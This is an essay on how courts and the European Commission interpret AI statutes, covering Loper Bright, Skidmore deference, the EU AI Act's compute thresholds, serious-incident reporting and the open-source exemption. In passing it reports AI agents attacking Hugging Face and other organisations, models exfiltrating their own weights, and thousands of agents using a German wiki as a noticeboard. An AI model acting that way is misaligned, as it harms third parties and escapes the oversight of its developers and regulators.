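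This matters for AI because legislators introduce many more bills than they pass. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, so the governor's veto does not show that the legislature wanted to leave developers unregulated. The Remote Access Security Act is a federal bill to extend export controls to chips that customers use over the internet, but its introduction does not prove that existing law fails to cover those chips.

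Eskridge finds some sense in the cases, which he reads as a presumption in favour of settled interpretations that people have come to rely on. A new AI statute will have few such interpretations, so an argument from the legislature's later inaction will be weak, whether a developer or a regulator makes it.

### When an agency fills the silence

A government agency is often the first body to interpret a silent statute. For example, the regulator in charge of the invented clause might issue a rule that "paid service" includes any free download that brings the developer a commercial benefit, such as customers for its other products.

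For forty years after the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, American courts would have judged such a rule by asking first whether Congress had settled the precise point and then, if the statute was silent or ambiguous, whether the agency's answer was reasonable. If it was, the court had to accept it, even if the court would have read the statute differently. The theory was that when Congress left a point open, it implicitly left the decision to the agency. The regulator could have argued that "paid" is ambiguous, because people pay for things in ways other than money.

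The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had objected to a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute expressly allowed such charges for some groups of vessels but was silent about theirs. The Court was asked to overrule *Chevron*, or at least to hold that such silence is not an ambiguity requiring deference (Ballotpedia, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*). It overruled *Chevron*. Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is unclear. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, which courts must find with the ordinary tools of interpretation.

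Under *Loper Bright*, an agency can still win when a statute is silent. The Court sent the fishing cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the companies had to pay. Congress may also expressly give an agency discretion, for example by letting the AI regulator define "paid service", and a court will then check only whether the agency stayed within that grant and acted reasonably. But silence no longer counts as such a grant. Without one, a judge would decide independently whether a free download can be a paid service, and would probably say no. The judge might find the regulator's reasoning helpful but would not have to follow it.

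The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle for an agency that claims a very large power. In a 2000 case that helped form the doctrine, the Supreme Court rejected the Food and Drug Administration's claim to authority over cigarettes under a general statute on drugs and medical devices. The Court held that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such economic and political importance "in so cryptic a fashion". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear congressional authorisation before the Environmental Protection Agency could make power companies shift away from coal.

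The doctrine's effect on the invented statute depends on what the regulator tries to do. A rule requiring a few more developers to file a report is probably too modest to raise a major question, though a court may still reject the regulator's reading of "paid service". If the regulator instead used the clause to require a licence for open-weight release, it would be claiming control over a whole method of distributing software based on a duty to publish a document. A court would almost certainly ask where Congress had authorised that control.

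### When the developer faces a penalty

American courts share the German reluctance to punish people by analogy. Under the rule of lenity, they resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a statute on stolen motor vehicles did not cover an aeroplane. Justice Holmes thought the statute's words would make ordinary people picture vehicles on land. He refused to extend them on a guess that Congress would have used broader words if it had thought of aircraft. The AI regulator needs a court to make the same guess about free downloads.

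The Court refused to apply lenity in *Smith* because a defendant needs more than a possible narrower reading. Lenity applies only if real doubt remains after the court has tried the other methods of interpretation.

The related principle of fair notice protects people from punishment under a rule they could not reasonably have known about, and it can also apply to civil fines. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the EPA's reading of its own regulations on hazardous chemicals but cancelled the company's fine because the regulations had not made that reading reasonably clear. Similarly, if a court held that the clause covers free downloads, a developer that had published its weights before the ruling might escape a fine, but developers that published afterward would have to file a report.

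### The European Court of Justice

The Court of Justice of the European Union gives purpose a larger role than American courts now do. It regularly considers a provision's wording together with its context and the objectives of the law that contains it. One practical reason is that EU legislation exists in 24 official languages, all equally authentic, so a close argument about one word in one language may fail in another. Another is that EU laws open with recitals that set out their aims, which judges can use to interpret the provisions.

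*Sturgeon v Condor* (2009) shows how far this method can go. An EU regulation gave airline passengers a fixed sum if the airline cancelled their flight. For long delays, it required assistance such as meals, but no provision granted the fixed sum. The Court nevertheless extended the sum to passengers who arrive at least three hours late. It reasoned that the regulation aimed to protect passengers, and that those on delayed flights lose a similar amount of time to those whose flights are cancelled. Airlines objected that the legislature had deliberately treated delays and cancellations differently, but the Court confirmed its ruling in 2012.

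If the invented clause were in an EU regulation, a regulator could make the same argument about people who download a model and people who pay to use it. A recital about protecting the public would greatly help the regulator, while one about consumers and fair trading would help the developer. The Court also has a counterpart to fair notice. It held in 1984 that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, so it might extend the duty but still refuse to uphold a fine for a release that had already happened.

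### The evidence that would settle it

The invented clause is too short to show whether its drafters left something out deliberately or by mistake. A court would need evidence from outside the clause, and some kinds are much stronger than others.

| Evidence | Effect on the free download |
|---|---|
| Before enactment, a committee deleted the words "or publishing its weights" | The omission was a choice, so the developer may publish without a report |
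| Another section, drafted at the same time, covers "offering or publishing" a model | The omission was probably a choice |
| The stated aim is to inform the public before anyone can obtain a model, and no legislator mentioned downloads | The omission looks like an unplanned gap, which a German court or the Court of Justice might fill and an American court would probably leave to the legislature |
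| A bill to add downloads failed two years later | Little or none |
| The statute lets the regulator add "other forms of distribution" by rule | The developer owes no report until the regulator makes such a rule |

Without any of this evidence, the developer has the better case in an American court, because "paid" is an ordinary word and a free download is not a paid service. The result is less certain in the Court of Justice, though the developer would still have a strong defence against a fine.

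## How does a provisional reading of a statute differ from a considered one?

A developer often has to decide whether a statute covers its model before any court has considered the question. It may have readings of the statute from a news report, a law firm's note, or a regulator's draft guidelines, but some of these deserve more trust than others.

A provisional reading is a first or interim view of what a statute means, not yet tested against the full text, the statute's purpose and history, and opposing arguments. A considered reading is one that someone with authority or responsibility to decide has reached after weighing all of these. These labels are not legal terms, but courts draw much the same distinction in other words. The distinction concerns how someone reached a reading, not whether it is correct, so a provisional reading may be more accurate than a considered one.

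### How American courts weigh an agency's reading

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant sued for overtime for the nights they stayed on the premises in case of fire. The federal statute on working hours did not settle whether waiting counted as work. The official in charge of the statute suggested that employers should count the waiting time but not the hours for sleeping and eating. The Supreme Court held that his view did not bind judges but could guide them. Its weight would depend on how thoroughly he had considered the matter, how sound his reasoning was, and whether he had been consistent. The Court left this test in place when it ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright*.

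Under the test, courts give little weight to readings that an agency produces in bulk. In *United States v. Mead* (2001), an importer challenged a customs letter that classified its day planners as bound diaries, which carried a tariff. The Court noted that 46 customs offices issued 10,000 to 15,000 such letters a year. It held that the letter deserved respect only to the extent that its reasoning was persuasive.

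American courts have a separate test for an agency's reading of its own regulations. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), police sergeants in St Louis claimed overtime, and the Labor Department explained in a brief how its regulations applied to them. The department was not a party to the case and had no past decision to defend, so the Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the brief expressed the department's "fair and considered judgment", and it accepted the explanation.

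*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a dispute over a veteran's disability benefits, made this kind of deference harder to get. A court must first try to work out what the regulation means. If real ambiguity remains, it may accept the agency's reading only if that reading is reasonable, draws on the agency's expertise and represents its official position. A speech by a mid-level official does not qualify, nor does an argument the agency devised for the lawsuit. The Court also refuses to defer to a reading that takes people by surprise. Drug companies had already benefited from that limit in 2012, after the Labor Department announced a reading that would have made them liable for years of unpaid overtime for a practice it had never objected to.

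*Auer* and *Kisor* apply only to regulations, so they would not help an agency interpret an AI statute. They would matter if the agency made a rule about "other forms of distribution" and later had to explain whether the rule covered sharing weights with a research partner.

### Who decides what the EU AI Act means

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act with final authority. National courts also interpret it, but they can refer doubtful questions to the Court of Justice, and courts whose decisions cannot be appealed generally must do so. The European Commission accepts the Court's final authority in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It states that the guidelines do not bind providers, but that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that thinks the guidelines are wrong still has to take them seriously,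 because the Commission can fine it.

### From a news report to a judgment

The table arranges six common kinds of reading roughly from the most provisional to the most considered.

| Reading | Who gives it, and after weighing what | Whom it binds | What a developer may use it for | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press summary | A reporter, often from interviews and a few provisions | Nobody | Learning that a question exists | A correction or a later story |
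| Law-firm note | Lawyers, from the text and official documents | Nobody | Finding the relevant provisions | A new note, if the firm writes one |
| Draft guidelines | Agency staff, before hearing objections | Nobody | Preparing a response | The agency expects to revise them |
| Final guidelines | The agency, usually after hearing objections | The agency, to a limited extent | Predicting enforcement and contesting a fine | The agency amends or withdraws them |
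| Advisory opinion | The agency, on facts that one company supplies | Often the agency, towards that company | Acting on the facts it disclosed | The agency withdraws it |
| Judgment | Judges, after argument from both sides | The parties and usually lower courts | Planning with some confidence | An appeal, a later case or a new statute |

A more considered reading is not always more binding. Final guidelines often rest on wider argument than an advisory opinion, because the agency writing the opinion may hear only from the company that asked for it. But the opinion may give that company a firmer promise than guidelines would. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, promises not to proceed against a company that followed its advice in good faith, provided that the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops the conduct promptly if the agency withdraws the advice. In many cases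 before the EU's Court of Justice, an official called an advocate general publishes a thoroughly considered opinion that does not bind the judges or anyone else.

Press summaries can mislead without containing a plain mistake. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a range of fines under the AI Act, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. That maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI. For providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the limit is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher.

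### How the Commission's numbers changed in 2025

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models began as a provisional reading by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office published its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) on 22 April and invited comments until 22 May. It called the text a working document and repeatedly described its approach as preliminary. In the trade press, *AI model providers see EU Commission's early view on general-purpose AI rules* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also presented the text as an "early view". Member states saw a later version on 30 June, and the Commission published the guidelines on 18 July.

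The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, but gives no figure for either. A recital mentions models with at least a billion parameters trained on "a large amount of data". To turn this into a compute threshold, the AI Office estimated the training compute of four models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a forty-fold difference, and the Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

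In July the Commission raised the threshold to 10^23. It explained in a footnote that several of its earlier examples did not represent the models the Act should cover, because academic groups or research non-profits had trained them only for research. Three of the four April examples were above the April threshold, but only one, an image generator, is above the July threshold.

| | April paper | July guidelines |
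|---|---|---|
| Compute above which a model normally counts as general-purpose | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Outputs that the test covers | Text or images | Text, speech, or images or video made from text |
| Compute above which someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | One third of the original model's training compute |
| Substitute if the modifier cannot know or estimate the original's compute | None needed | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24 if the original has systemic risk |

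The legal effect of the general-purpose test changed too. In April the AI Office proposed a presumption that a developer above the threshold would have had to rebut. The July guidelines have only an "indicative criterion", which is easier to reconcile with the Act, because the Act sets a presumption at 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk but none for general-purpose models as a class.

The rule on modifiers changed more. The April threshold was a fixed amount of computation. In July, the Commission instead measured a modification against the original model, explaining that training a larger model on the same new data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would have covered modest changes to large models.

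Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune it. Under the April proposal, the company would presumably have been a provider, because it used about seventeen times the threshold. Under the July guidelines, the threshold is a third of the original model's training compute, or about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the company used far less than that.

A reader who relied on summaries could easily have reached the wrong answer. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines* correctly reported the April figure of 3 × 10^21, but anyone who relied on the note after July would have used a threshold at least ten times too low. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a third of 10^23 FLOP as a threshold for all general-purpose models, but the July guidelines use that figure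 only when the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute. The company in the example does know the original model's compute, so if it followed the overview's list, it would wrongly conclude that it had become a provider.

The July text is weaker than the April paper on at least one point, its treatment of a modifier who pushes a model over the systemic-risk threshold. Under the April paper, if the original model had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier added 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the modifier would have taken on the duties for models with systemic risk. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risk, since the original developer had no duty to do so. The July section on modifiers omits this rule without explanation. Its one-third test sets the threshold for this modification at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the modifier would normally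 not be a provider at all. The Commission could still argue that the modification had changed the model significantly, because the test is only indicative.

### Is a cybersecurity breach a "serious incident"?

The July guidelines also contain a reading that the Commission supported with much less argument. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition of the term covers any incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that causes one of four harms, directly or indirectly:

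- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which a model becomes part of when someone adds components such as a user interface. The Commission addressed this mismatch in a single paragraph, which applied the four harms to incidents involving models and added serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Its examples are cyberattacks and the removal of weights from the developer's control (exfiltration), whether by a thief or by the model itself. On this reading, a serious breach counts even if none of the four harms follows.

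Applying the four harms to models is easy to defend. The Act imposes the reporting duty on providers of models, and Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". A definition that covered models only once they were part of a system would leave out much of what happens during development.

Adding cybersecurity breaches is harder to justify. None of the four harms is a security breach as such. A separate provision of the Act requires providers to protect their models, and Recital 115 covers cybersecurity and incident reporting in separate sentences. A provider can therefore argue that the legislature chose to require protection against breaches but not reports of them. The Commission reasons that a breach may affect the provider's duties to manage systemic risk and keep the model secure. That is a good reason to want a report, especially about stolen weights,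 which nobody can recall, but weaker support for reading the existing definition to include breaches.

People who answered the April consultation could not criticise a draft of this reading, because the paper did not discuss serious incidents. Experts and companies did discuss incident reporting while drafting the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that providers can use to show compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. Only providers that signed the code's safety chapter have committed to such a deadline. The Commission later drafted fuller guidance on serious incidents, but only for high-risk AI systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that this guidance does not cover the duty for models.

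An American court applying *Skidmore* would probably give the modifier rule more weight than the reading of "serious incident", although both come from the same document. The Commission published a draft of the modifier rule, heard comments, changed it and gave reasons. It used one clause to justify adding cybersecurity breaches to "serious incident".

The Commission had to start applying its reading in 2026, after AI agents attacked other organisations' systems. An attack on a developer's own servers is plainly a breach "related to the model". The phrase less clearly covers an attack *by* a model on another company, such as the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face. The duty to manage systemic risk supports including such attacks, although the duty to protect the model from attack supports a narrower reading. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If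 We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

Companies' incident reports do not settle the question. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report after researchers found that agents had used a German wiki as a noticeboard. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI may have thought the law required the report, or it may have filed it out of caution.

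The Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats this in its headline as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but concedes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and added that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches. A court may eventually have to decide that question.

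### Is every reading provisional until a court rules?

A sceptic may think there is no real difference between a provisional reading and a considered one. If only a court can settle what a statute means, every earlier reading is a guess, however many people the regulator consulted. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly described the law in 1897 as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". The July guidelines lend this view some support. Their formal title describes them as a draft whose content the Commission approved, and the Commission says it may amend or withdraw them. Agencies also change their readings of an unchanged statute, as the US Commerce Department did on remote access to advanced chips.

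But courts change their minds too, as the Supreme Court did about *Chevron*. If a reading is provisional whenever somebody might later replace it, judgments are provisional too, and the word doesn't distinguish them from other readings. Holmes's view also allows some prophecies to be better than others. In August 2025, a developer could know without a judgment that the July guidelines were a better predictor of the Commission's enforcement than the April paper.

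Readings also differ in how much reliance they justify, and courts recognise this even when a reading turns out to be wrong. In 1973 the US Supreme Court reviewed a chemical company's conviction for discharging waste into a river without a permit. For decades, regulations published by the Army Corps of Engineers had treated the statute as covering only waste that obstructed shipping. The Court rejected that reading but held that the company should have had the chance to show that the regulations had misled it.

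Informal advice gives much less protection. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a federal agency's local representatives told Idaho farmers who asked that it would insure their replanted wheat, but the agency's published regulations excluded the crop. When drought destroyed the wheat, the Court refused to make the agency pay. The results in the two cases differ partly because the farmers were claiming public money, while the chemical company was resisting punishment. The company had also relied on a formal and longstanding position, while the farmers had relied on a mistaken answer from local representatives.

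European law makes similar distinctions. In a 2005 case about a cartel of pipe manufacturers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines on fines without good reason, because companies are entitled to equal treatment and may have legitimate expectations. But those guidelines concerned how the Commission uses its discretion, and expectations cannot override a clear provision of EU law. Private legal advice gives companies even less protection. In *Schenker* (2013), freight companies argued that they should escape a fine because their lawyers had told them their agreement was lawful. The Court held that mistaken legal advice was no defence.

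A promise by the European Commission about enforcement is safer to rely on than its interpretation of a statute, because the Commission itself decides how to enforce. The Commission promised that, until August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. A signatory could rely on that promise against the Commission.

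Relying on an official reading mainly helps a developer when that reading is lenient. The company that used 5 × 10^22 FLOP for fine-tuning can point to the July guidelines if the Commission tries to fine it. If the Court of Justice later decides that the company was a provider, the company will have to comply, but it will have a strong argument against punishment for its past conduct.

A provider that disputes the Commission's reading of "serious incident" has no such protection, because the guidelines contradict its position. It can report every serious breach, and so disclose its security failures to the regulator, or withhold a report and risk a fine. If the Court of Justice later adopted a narrower reading, it would normally apply that reading from the date the duty began, so the law would never have required the provider to report a breach that fell outside it.

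## What does the EU AI Act leave unsaid about training and open release?

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models by placing duties on their "providers". A company becomes a provider by developing a model, or having one developed, and placing it on the EU market. No article requires permission to start a training run or to publish weights. The main uncertainties are whether any duties apply to a company during training, and which duties remain if it releases the weights openly.

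### Research and development before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI model from the Act until someone places the model on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 extends the exclusion to product-oriented work, so it covers companies that hope to sell their models as well as universities. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model similarly excepts models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

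The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This limit probably does not apply to the 2026 evaluations in which three of Anthropic's models breached real organisations, because Anthropic had meant to run a simulation. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes the breaches to a configuration mistake that left the test environments connected to the internet. However, Anthropic could not rely on Article 2(8) for any model already on the market.

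### When a model reaches the market

A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Recital 97 lists software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of doing this. Uploading weights to Hugging Face therefore counts, and the European Commission's guidelines treat the developer, not the host, as the provider.

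The Act's model rules cover only releases made in the course of a "commercial activity", so some open releases fall outside them. The guidelines refer to the EU's general guide to product law, under which occasional supplies by hobbyists or charities normally do not count as commercial. A student who posts a model once is therefore probably not a provider, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its other products probably is.

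A developer can also try to keep its model off the EU market by clearly excluding distribution and use there. According to the guidelines, if another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. The guidelines do not address whether a licence term alone counts as clear exclusion when anyone in the EU can still download the model.

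### The threshold and the two-week deadline

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in an annex.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Training on this scale takes months of planning, so a developer usually knows early whether the model will meet the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before the main pre-training run begins and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, they should track their actual use in case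 the total rises. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was reached.

The hardest textual question in the Act's model rules is how a company can owe the Commission a notice before it has finished training if the Act does not apply to development before release.

### Two readings of the duty to notify

A developer can argue that it has no obligations before release, because Article 2(8) excludes "any" development activity and Article 52 applies to providers, who by definition place models on the market. On this reading, the words "will be met" in Article 52 would still apply to a company that has released a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and plans further training that will take it past 10^25.

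The Commission reads Article 52 as a specific rule about what happens before release. Recital 112 supports this reading. It says that providers can know whether a model will meet the threshold before training ends, and that early notice helps the AI Office anticipate new models. It adds that early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out once a model is public. These explanations would make little sense if the duty to notify normally began on release.

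Suppose a company settles its training plan on 1 February and starts a 100-day run on 1 March, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP a day for a total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The run passes the threshold on 3 April, and the company publishes the weights on 1 October. On the Commission's reading, the company must notify by 15 February. If the duty begins only on release, the deadline is 15 October, two weeks after the weights became public. The early notice that Recital 112 describes as especially important for open models would then arrive too late to be useful.

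The Court of Justice does not let a recital override an article, so Recital 112 cannot settle the matter alone. But the two articles can both have effect if Article 2(8) leaves the company free to train as it likes, while Article 52 requires it to tell the Commission if it plans to market the result. This is the better reading, and it explains why the guidelines refer to training "with a view to" marketing. The Commission's own questions-and-answers page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, states less precisely that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, without mentioning any plan to market it.

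The Act does not define a plan to market, and such a plan is difficult to prove. A company might call a training run research, then decide to release the model after seeing how well it performs. The Commission could argue that the duty to notify began with the plan if the company's budget or promises to investors already assumed a product. A company that was undecided would have a good case for notifying only once it decided to release the model.

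### Do the safety duties also begin during training?

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission holds that these duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which in its view starts with the main pre-training run.

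That claim has less support than the duty to notify. Article 55 has no equivalent of "will be met". The Commission relies on recitals that mention the model's "entire lifecycle", but the Act never defines the term, and the Commission chose for itself when the lifecycle starts. Recital 114 calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market, but a developer can accept this and still read it as a condition of lawful release. On that reading, the developer would have to finish the evaluations before October but would not break the Act by leaving them until shortly before then.

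The two views produce different results if something goes wrong before release. Suppose a company leaves the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief copies them in May, and the company then cancels the release. On the Commission's view, the company had a duty from March to protect the weights and may have broken it. On the developer's view, the Act never applied, because the company never put the model on the market. The Commission's view serves the Act's purpose better, since stolen weights are as dangerous as published ones. But the Court of Justice requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, and a lifecycle that the Commission defined in non-binding guidelines is a weak basis for a fine.

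### Models that a company keeps for itself

A company may train a frontier model and use it only internally. The definition of placing on the market requires a supply, and a company does not ordinarily supply a model to itself. Recital 97 nevertheless addresses internal use, stating that the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

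The European Commission's examples of placing on the market include a model that a company runs only internally, if that use is essential to something the company supplies to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission infers this by reading an exception in a recital in reverse, and it stretches the word "supply". The aim is sensible, because otherwise a bank could train its own model to decide on loans and have none of the Act's duties for model providers.

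The word "essential" is hard to apply to a frontier developer. If an unreleased model screens every request to a chatbot that the company sells in Europe, the chatbot depends on it, and the Commission's example fits. But no current product depends on a model that designs experiments for the next model. Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, which the Commission could cite to deny them the internal-use exception. Losing the exception would still not make the company a provider if it had never marketed the model.

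The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, which may bring more under the Act than its example about internal processes suggests. If a company sells one version and keeps a more capable one for its own researchers, the duties apply to both. A company has a much stronger argument that the Act doesn't apply if it starts a new pre-training run and keeps everything from it inside the research department. That argument could cover a model that speeds up the company's AI research, however capable it is.

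The EU legislature amended the Act in 2026 and still regulated release more than development. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, simplifies documentation for smaller companies, and bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Recital 12 of the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. For providers, it limits the ban to placing systems on the market or putting them into service. Open-source release is also a factor in determining which corrections a provider can reasonably make. These provisions concern systems and a narrow group of harms, so they are modest evidence about models, but they make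 it harder to argue that the legislature overlooked training or open release.

### What the open-source exemption requires

Article 2(12) of the Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems, but not general-purpose models, which have their own, much narrower exemption in Articles 53 and 54. Article 2(12) is one likely source of the claim, often repeated, that the Act exempts open models.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission wants the information on use to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what others need to build it into a system. A provider that publishes the weights without this information has made an open-weight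 release but does not qualify for the exemption.

The licence requirement excludes more models, because the guidelines reject licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require separate terms once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence fails on the last point because it requires separate terms above 700 million monthly users. A licence that excludes people in the EU would also fail, because the guidelines forbid unfair discrimination by country of origin. A developer therefore cannot use such a licence to keep its model off the EU market and still claim the exemption there.

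Safety restrictions are harder to classify. One paragraph of the guidelines allows almost no limits on use beyond crediting the author and sharing on similar terms, but a later one permits proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The later paragraph should prevail because it addresses safety restrictions directly, but a company that forbids a long list of merely unwelcome uses would be taking a risk.

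This question applies to many popular models. Of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models that Chae and colleagues examined, 61.4 per cent had permissive open-source licences, which would normally satisfy the licence condition. Another 17.8 per cent had custom licences with use restrictions, and each of these would need a separate check. A further 15 per cent had no explicit licence. A provider that grants no licence has not given the rights that the Act requires, even if anyone can download the model.

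The Commission limits the exemption to providers that make no money from the model. This rules out charging for the model, advertising on the only site that hosts it, and collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. The condition comes from Recital 103. The articles that contain the exemption do not mention money, so a provider that met every condition in them could challenge the Commission's condition in court.

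A provider that qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or an information package for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It still has to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. These duties remain because publishing weights reveals little about the data behind them. The legislature lifted some duties to supply information only for models whose release already provides much of it, rather than rewarding openness in general.

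### Two open-weight models, duty by duty

The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk. Suppose two American companies publish new models on Hugging Face, both under qualifying licences and neither for profit. One company trained its model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Duty | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | No | Yes |
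| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office (Article 53) | Exempt | Yes |
| Give information to companies building on the model (Article 53) | Exempt | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy (Article 53) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data (Article 53) | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54) | Exempt | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (Article 55) | No | Yes |
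| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure (Article 55) | No | Yes |

For the smaller model, "No" marks a duty that never applied, and "Exempt" marks one that would have applied to a closed model of the same size. Publishing openly gives the smaller company three exemptions and the larger company none.

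If the smaller company distilled its model from a much larger one, the model may be far more capable than its training compute would lead one to expect. The Commission can correct for this by designating the model as one with systemic risk. The company would then lose its three exemptions and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. But those duties begin only when the Commission informs the company of its decision, and by then the weights may have been public for months.

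The larger company can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the required level of capability moves with the most advanced models, so this argument gets easier as the frontier advances past models of this size. The company must supply the evidence, and benchmark results would help. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The company's duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument. If it does, the model no longer counts as one with systemic risk, and the open-source exemption should become available.

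### Safety duties for a file that anyone can copy

The larger company must comply with Article 55 even though it cannot control downloaded copies. It can test the model and protect the weights before release, but once the weights are public, protecting them from theft serves no purpose. It must also report serious incidents, though it may learn of them only from the press.

The Code of Practice, the voluntary route to showing compliance, deals with some of this. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the code recognises how hard it is to monitor open models after release. The report says the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models. The code's security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes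 them, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one already available to download.

These provisions are sensible, but they leave the central decision, whether to release the weights, to the developer. Neither Article 55 nor the code sets a level of danger above which a developer must keep its weights private. The duty to mitigate systemic risks might still require this in some cases. If testing shows that a model can help people make biological weapons, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, withholding the weights may be the only mitigation that works. The Commission could then argue that publication itself breaches Article 55. The developer would reply that the legislature expressly imposed duties on open models with systemic risk without forbidding them, but this shows only that some such releases can be lawful.

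A company that does not sign the code must show in another way that it complies. The European Commission expects the company to explain how its measures compare with the code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its model.

### What developers on Hugging Face write about the Act

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face for references to the Act. They collected about 4.2 million cards describing models, datasets and applications, along with discussions and change records up to September 2026. Two coders sorted the matches by hand. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033 per cent, mentioned the Act in a relevant way.

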